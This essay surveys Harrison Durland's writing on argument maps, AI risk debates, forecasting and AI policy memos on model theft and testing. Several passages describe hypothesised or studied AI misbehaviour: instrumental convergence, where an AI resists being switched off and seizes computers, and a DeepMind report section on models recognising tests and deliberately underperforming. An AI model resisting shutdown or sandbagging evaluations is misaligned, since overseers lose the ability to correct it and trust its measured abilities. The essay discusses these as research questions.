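Another EA Forum commenter thought that more mapping would not make AI safety much clearer. The commenter argued that experts disagree because of intuitions they cannot fully put into words, and a map can hold only what somebody has written down. Durland thinks that some of these disputes involve unstated assumptions that people could spell out, such as what to believe before there is any evidence. A map would help with those, but not with the feel for how models behave that a researcher develops over years of working with them.

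The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar point, without mentioning Durland, in *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*. He was once on a panel about why people disagree over AI risk. The closest the panel came to an answer was that some people trust a theoretical argument for an explosion in machine intelligence, while others trust the general rule that things rarely change very fast, and neither side had a factual error to correct. The essay dates from spring 2026, and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) released a reading of it on May 20.

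Alexander's main example is the claim that lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if it is true, you can't conclude that lockdowns are bad without knowing how large the harm is, what the benefits are and which lockdown is meant. He thinks a map with enough circles to show all this would be more trouble than it is worth. He also doubts that anyone would use it, since people on the internet like attacking opponents and rarely set out to have an argument.

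Jamie Joyce replied for the Society Library, a nonprofit that maps public controversies, in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*. The reply is undated and also doesn't mention Durland. According to a note on it, Claude rewrote it in Alexander's style. Joyce agrees that people arguing online will not use maps, but says the real users are people outside the argument, such as a council member who has to vote tomorrow. Durland had made much the same argument against Leverage three years earlier. On lockdowns, Joyce thinks the questions about size, benefits and alternatives belong on the map, each with its own evidence. Many of these questions would also come up when using COILS.

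The Society Library's map of the dispute over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant, contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence. It took about 8,000 hours and was still unfinished when the grant ran out. Even if each reader saved 20 hours, as in the example above, it would take 400 readers to make up for the hours spent. Joyce names a mediator, a senator and OpenAI's policy team among those who have asked for the organisation's help. These requests answer Alexander's doubt about whether anyone wants such maps, but they do not show that the people who asked made better decisions. Joyce also says that the Society Library now builds maps ten times as large with AI, and maps that took less work would need far fewer readers to be worthwhile.

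### Language models as map-makers

Durland's first Georgetown article appeared on November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *From Laboratories to Language Models*, from late 2023 or soon after, he reconsidered his doubts about software that analyses arguments, because a language model might learn common sense even though nobody can write down rules for it.

Durland argues that experiments are valuable partly because outsiders can check whether a researcher followed the procedure. American intelligence analysts have to consider "plausible alternative hypotheses", but it is hard to prove that an analyst failed to do so. A journal could instead require authors to run their arguments through a particular language model and print the objections it generates in an appendix. If the model repeatedly generated a strong objection that an author had ignored, readers could treat the omission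 as negligence.

The use closest to his maps is what he calls smart search. A researcher could report that a model had looked through 72 listed articles and found no rebuttal to a certain argument. How much this is worth depends on how often the model misses one. Suppose that half of all such arguments have a rebuttal somewhere in the articles, and that the model finds 90% of the rebuttals and never invents any. After an empty search, the chance that a rebuttal exists is

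$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 9\%$$

Durland also expected models to label large amounts of text, work that he and dozens of other interns had spent hundreds of hours doing for a terrorism database. More speculatively, he thought there was a more than 10% chance that by 2030 researchers would find it worthwhile to test a planned government reorganisation on simulated people.

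Overall, Durland forecast a more than 25% chance that AI would make policy analysis significantly more efficient or rigorous within four years, or by about the end of 2027. He expected that within two years models would be able to search many long documents by meaning, and they now do this routinely. Policy analysts have been slower to change. The OECD's *AI in Government* describes the use of AI in evaluating policies as limited and mostly experimental. Durland had expected that most analysts would be reluctant to adopt the tools even if they worked, and hoped that people in AI policy would adopt them first.

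The case for building a map is less clear if a model can search the literature whenever someone asks. One reason to still build one is that people who share a map can check and correct the same entry, whereas two people who ask a model the same question may get different answers and never find out. Joyce would be happy for models to take over once they can do the work "reliably and auditably on their own".

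Language models can also draw the maps. V. J. Meyer's thesis *AMTAIR* describes a system that turns writing about AI risk into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. A language model first reads the text and lists what influences what. In Meyer's example, the development of general AI leads to an intelligence explosion, which leads to AI systems that seek power, which threaten humanity's existence. A person can correct this structure before the model extracts probabilities from the text.

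Meyer illustrates the second stage with a 65% chance of existential catastrophe if AI systems seek power, 0.1% if they do not, and 10% overall. Together these imply that the chance of power-seeking is about 15%:

$$0.65p + 0.001(1-p) = 0.10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.15$$

An author who thought power-seeking was likely would see that one of the numbers must be wrong. Halving the chance of power-seeking would reduce the overall risk to about 5%. The author could not spot the error or calculate the new risk from a map with labelled links but no numbers.

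The probabilities are also the weakest part, because most authors do not give any. In a practice text about a garden, the system translates "we usually don't run the sprinkler" into a 1% chance that the sprinkler runs when it rains, though many people would use "usually" for something that fails one time in five. Meyer left full validation of these translations for later. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight such probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024.

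According to Meyer, researchers began using the extracted structure without probabilities, which supports Durland's view that a map can be useful before anyone adds numbers. But the links in that structure, like those in MTAIR, show only what influences what. If a study behind any of them proved flawed, the network would not show which links to check.

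## His judgments on AI risk arguments and AI policy

Durland has written far more about how to argue over AI risk than about how large the risk is. His own view appears in short comments on other people's posts and in memos for classes at Georgetown University. In his quick takes as Marcel2, he says the claim that there is a more than 1% chance that AI threatens humanity's existence "stands up quite well against most current scrutiny". In an April 2023 memo, he cited a 2022 survey in which 48% of machine learning researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

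On LessWrong, where he comments as HarrisonDurland, he counted himself in early 2023 among the fence-sitters whom a warning about AI should persuade. The two positions are compatible, since 1% is a low threshold that someone can meet while being unsure about almost everything else. He has also argued the alarming side of whether a powerful AI would bother to kill people. He wrote that watching them, in case they plotted against it or started forest fires out of spite, might take more resources than killing them, but added that he didn't know how such a system would think. He is sceptical of particular arguments and finds bad ones on both sides.

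### Burden of proof and reference classes

People who disagree about AI risk often also disagree about who has to prove what. A sceptic says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that putting the risk above 1% is such a claim. A safety advocate, also without citing any evidence about AI, answers that the sceptic is the one making the extraordinary claim, by being more than 99% sure that nothing will go wrong.

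Durland thinks talk of "burdens" is vague and a little moralising. He would rather ask what people should assume by default, before they have definitive evidence, and why. To get a starting estimate, he asks which reference class, or group of past cases, building artificial general intelligence (AGI) belongs to, and how often things in that class have turned out to be dangerous.

He thinks the default estimate of AI risk should not be "roughly zero until proven otherwise", because experts disagree and the basic story seems plausible to him. Intelligence made humans very powerful, misaligned goals are common among people and already visible in AI models, and engineers often fail to get a technology right on the first few tries.

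He also expects the question to make it clear that AGI does not belong in the class of all technologies ever. A sceptic can simply disagree. These are three classes that someone might propose:

| Reference class | Record so far | Objection to using it |
|---|---|---|
| All new technologies | Thousands of cases, no human extinction | Almost none of them could have killed everyone. |
| Technologies that their own builders feared | A few cases, such as nuclear weapons, and no human extinction | A few cases cannot give a reliable rate. |
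| Arrivals of a more intelligent species | Humans have wiped out many other species. | People design and train AI, while no other species designed humans. |

The size of the class also affects the answer. By a common rule of thumb, Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of disaster after *n* cases without one is 1/(*n* + 2). A thousand harmless technologies give a risk of about 0.1%. If someone lists only eight technologies that their builders feared, the same rule gives 10%. The dividing line is at 98 cases:

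$$\frac{1}{98+2} = 1\%$$

Anyone who picks a smaller class will get a risk above 1%, even from a class of eight kitchen appliances. The number is high only because eight cases are little evidence, so the class alone can't show whether the risk exceeds 1%. One also needs reasons to think that AGI resembles the cases in it. Durland's question at least gets people to discuss those reasons. Two people who have named their classes can argue about whether AGI is more like electricity or nuclear weapons, which is more useful than arguing about who has the burden of proof.

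### A dataset of past warnings

Sceptics often support the "all technologies" class with a list of old panics, such as fears about bicycles or electricity. Durland thinks these lists leave out technologies that people had good reason to fear, and make worries about AI seem no better founded than worries about electricity. He asked several people in AI safety whether anyone had compiled a dataset of past predictions of technological doom, and found none. He suggested paying researchers up to $20,000 to make one in about two months. It would record whether the people who gave each warning were building the technology, and whether their argument could have survived scrutiny at the time. He marked the proposal as low confidence.

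In a comment on research into old forecasts, Durland asked for a similar record of how often the sceptics were right and whether they were right for the reasons they gave. He imagined a finding that futurists had often answered the sceptics' first objections and the sceptics had never replied, which debaters call dropping an argument, but he thought such a neat result was unlikely.

He has also warned against judging forecasters by a list of hits and misses. One post praised Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, for foreseeing that there would be millions of AIs and that engineers would still use deep learning. Durland replied that one should compare Drexler with other forecasters, who may have expected the same things. The dataset would need a similar comparison with people who wrongly said a technology was safe.

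No such dataset can include a warning of human extinction that came true, because nobody would be left to enter it. Suppose that 100 past technologies each had a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. The chance of surviving all of them is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

The people in that lucky 37% would count no extinctions in 100 cases, just as they would if every technology had been safe. Durland mentioned this survivorship problem but thought it less important than the others. It applies only to extinction and near-extinction, since smaller disasters leave plenty of people to record them.

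A reader with years of experience in industrial safety guessed that survivorship was a massive factor. The reader's example was the Y2K bug, where programmers did so much to prevent a disaster that many people decided there had never been a threat. The dataset could deal with this problem by recording whether anyone acted on each warning. The reader and Durland disagreed about climate change. The reader thought events were matching or exceeding scientists' predictions, while Durland's impression was that some scientists had predicted disasters within a few decades that never came. The researchers compiling the dataset would have to settle many disputes like this one, and $20,000 might not pay for much of that work.

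### Criticisms of safety advocates

Durland's complaints about safety advocates are mostly about how they sound to undecided readers. He called a claim in an early 2023 LessWrong post, that AIs were already superhuman at just about any task for which people could define a benchmark, "painfully overstated". He thought the post didn't need the claim, and that it would make undecided readers doubt the authors' judgment. He also worried that careless statements could undermine other people's efforts to persuade decision-makers.

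He was right about early 2023, when the best models still failed many mathematics problems that good students could solve. The claim is much closer to the truth in late 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

On May 8, 2023, Durland criticised the post *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* for ignoring what he saw as the main objection, which was the difficulty of stopping everyone from building AGI this century, or for the next 200 years. He argued that rival states may be unable to check on each other and that companies will look for loopholes. He thought a lasting ban was fairly implausible, but his complaint was that the post had no section on the problem.

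The arithmetic supports Durland if the ban is meant to be permanent. A ban with a 99% chance of holding in any given year has a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 13% chance of lasting two. But an advocate could reply that a ban needs to last only until researchers learn to build AGI safely. If that takes 20 years, the same ban has an 82% chance of lasting long enough.

When someone suggested openly asking government officials for "stupid regulations" to slow AI down, Durland said sarcastically that this was exactly the messaging the field needed. In another comment, he wrote that safety advocates should have extended more olive branches, if only so that others could see they had tried. In a note on strategy, he proposed that a useful message tells its audience something they don't already know, will believe, and are better off knowing. Telling policymakers that safety rules are stupid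 is unlikely to make them more willing to pass such rules.

If nobody can make a ban on AGI last, someone will have to make AGI safe. In February 2023, Durland described a deliberately gimmicky way to do this, which he called Top God Alignment. An AGI would simulate worlds containing other AGIs and punish any of those AGIs that rebelled, so that every AGI would behave well in case it was in a simulation. Durland did not expect this to work and presented it half-jokingly at parties.

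### Criticisms of sceptics

Instrumental convergence is the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue many of the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers, and fewer if people turned it off. It therefore has a reason to take over computers and stop people from interfering.

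Durland disliked a philosophy paper that disputes this. He doesn't name it, but the words he quotes from its abstract match J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow finds that agents with randomly selected desires would tend to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve their own desires and keep more choices open for later. He finds no such tendency towards the other means usually listed, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that instrumental convergence gives only weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

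Durland thought the paper was slow to make its reasoning clear and rather nitpicky, though he admitted that he hadn't reviewed it thoroughly. He objected that the abstract did not present random desires as a limitation, and he could not see what the result implied about the pi machine. This is a fair objection, because more computers help with calculating pi, whatever is true of a random goal. But if the goals of real AIs are not random, safety advocates also can't argue that almost any goal would be dangerous, and have to say which goals training is likely to produce.

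His other main exchange with sceptics was about dates. In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at under 1%. By this they meant AI that could do nearly all valuable work at about the cost of human labour or less. They multiplied the chances of ten steps. Engineers would have to invent the algorithms (60%), get AGI to learn faster than people do (40%), make it cheap to run (16%), build good cheap robots (60%) and greatly expand the production of chips and power (46%). The chance that no war, regulation or other disruption would derail all this was about 38%:

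$$0.60 \times 0.40 \times 0.16 \times 0.60 \times 0.46 \times 0.38 \approx 0.4\%$$

Durland told Sanders that the work had made him think more about the barriers and about how to combine probabilities. But he noticed that the forecast seemed to allow a decent chance of AGI by 2043, with robots, chips and energy holding it back. He thought even an expensive AGI should be able to help engineers with those problems, at least over ten years. He asked whether the forecast allowed for this or relied on how quickly earlier technologies had developed, and whether the chance would be much higher by 2053.

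This is another dispute about a reference class, since earlier technologies could not do research. If help from AGI raised the chances for running costs, robots and chips to 50%, 80% and 80%, the total would be about 2.9%, which is seven times higher but still low. Durland's question is therefore enough to cast doubt on the "under 1%" estimate. Someone who thinks transformative AGI by 2043 is *likely* would also have to dispute the first two steps or the chance of disruption.

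### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

In 2023 Durland could only ask whether AI would speed up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides much better evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview staff, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought help from AI was probably the main reason.

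The estimate is uncertain, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He also notes that someone looking only at publicly released models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration shows up when models Anthropic has kept internal are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case.

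Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work in October. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, it found that AI had automated some parts of AI research, but it found no significant acceleration of the whole process. Yet in an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

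Both statements could be true. If coding takes a fifth of a project's time and AI halves that time, the project is only 10% shorter. The lab's work may also have changed between October and late November, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term loosely.

METR's estimate supports part of what Durland suspected in the dispute about 2043, namely that AI can speed up the design of better AI. METR did not measure whether AI also speeds up the building of robots, chip factories and power stations, which the forecast depends on heavily.

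### How far a forecast might move

METR's findings surprised many people, including some at METR. Mowshowitz thinks anyone who changed their mind a great deal must have made a mistake in their earlier estimate. Durland's idea of a forecast's resilience suggests that a large change does not always mean the earlier estimate was mistaken.

In Durland's example, two people both say that something has a 50% chance of happening. One of them expects to give the same answer in half an hour. The other thinks it equally likely that by then the estimate will have become 75% or 25%. The second forecast is less resilient, but 50% is still the right number for now:

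$$0.5 \times 75\% + 0.5 \times 25\% = 50\%$$

The second person's estimate is certain to move by 25 points, but that doesn't make the current estimate a mistake. It would be a mistake to expect the estimate to rise on average without raising it now. Resilience also affects decisions, so someone deciding whether to support a bill has good reason to wait half an hour in the second case but not in the first.

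Durland did not know how to measure resilience. One simple measure would be the expected size of the change, which is 0 points for the first person and 25 for the second. When a reader asked how the idea related to putting probabilities on probabilities, Durland replied that he didn't follow the mathematics. In the same exchange he doubted the usefulness of "Knightian uncertainty", the idea that some things are too uncertain for probabilities. Resilience gives people another way to admit that they know very little while still stating a number that others can compare with their own.

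### Memos on model theft and testing, and an article on drones

In spring 2023, for a class on cyber operations, Durland wrote two memos to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about the theft of large AI models. His main argument was that a thief could avoid most of the cost of training one. Training GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, reportedly took millions of dollars' worth of computing, but the finished model was a file of less than a terabyte that anyone could run on rented computers for under $40 an hour. American limits on chip sales gave China a further motive for theft, because they made large models harder to train there.

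Durland expected AI companies to do too little to protect their models from theft. He reasoned that other people would suffer most of the harm if criminals used a stolen model for cyberattacks or to design pathogens, and that a company would lose few customers to a copy running in a country where it could not sell. In a memo to CISA, he recommended that the agency assess the risk, hire people who understood AI, share information about threats with AI companies and help develop security standards. A footnote suggested classing the makers of the largest models as critical infrastructure, which he thought might be the memo's most important idea. He wrote the memo in a hurry, did not confidently endorse all of it, and came to think CISA was the wrong agency to address.

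Since then, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish how they protect unreleased models from theft, though it largely lets them choose the measures. Durland warned that China might steal models that would help it do AI research, and METR's estimate suggests that such models now exist. Information besides the model files is also worth stealing. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other developers. Among other measures, Durland suggested hardware that limits the flow of data, which could slow the copying of a huge file but would not stop an employee from remembering a research result.

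He wrote his memo on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, in late 2023, and published it after a dispute over an appointment to the agency's AI Safety Institute. He disagreed with people who thought NIST's respected test of facial recognition software showed that it could also test language models. He argued that facial recognition can be checked against correct answers, but a model's persuasiveness can't. The government also had millions of labelled photographs of faces, and no similar advantage with text. He added that NIST had once made a questionable test of handwriting recognition, which used census employees' writing for training and high school students' writing for testing. Researchers came to prefer a remixed version, MNIST. He suggested that the government instead pay universities and companies to develop tests, for example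 through prizes.

A chemical engineer replied that any fixed test would soon be useless, because developers could train a model to pass it or the model could learn to recognise when it was being tested. Google DeepMind now examines the second possibility in a section of *Gemini 4 Argon* on whether the model notices tests and deliberately does badly. Keeping the test questions secret would help with the problem of developers training a model to pass. Durland thought NIST's facial recognition test might be valuable largely because the agency ran it in a way that made cheating hard, which is a reason to give NIST some role in testing language models too.

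In 2025 the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR's work at Anthropic is closer to the outside testing Durland wanted, although METR relies on donations and he had proposed federal funding. It also shows a weakness of leaving such testing to private groups, since METR needed Anthropic's permission to see the data and could not publish everything it found.

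Durland's article on autonomous drones, in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, opens with a scenario in which American forces are fighting insurgents in the Middle East in 2035, and asks which side the drones would help more. According to T.X. Hammes, Paul Scharre, Sarah Kreps and other scholars, autonomous weapons usually help whichever side is weaker or poorer. Durland offers questions for deciding whether they are right. The answer may differ by task. A few cheap drones might let insurgents destroy a convoy, while only a rich army could afford enough to watch every road.
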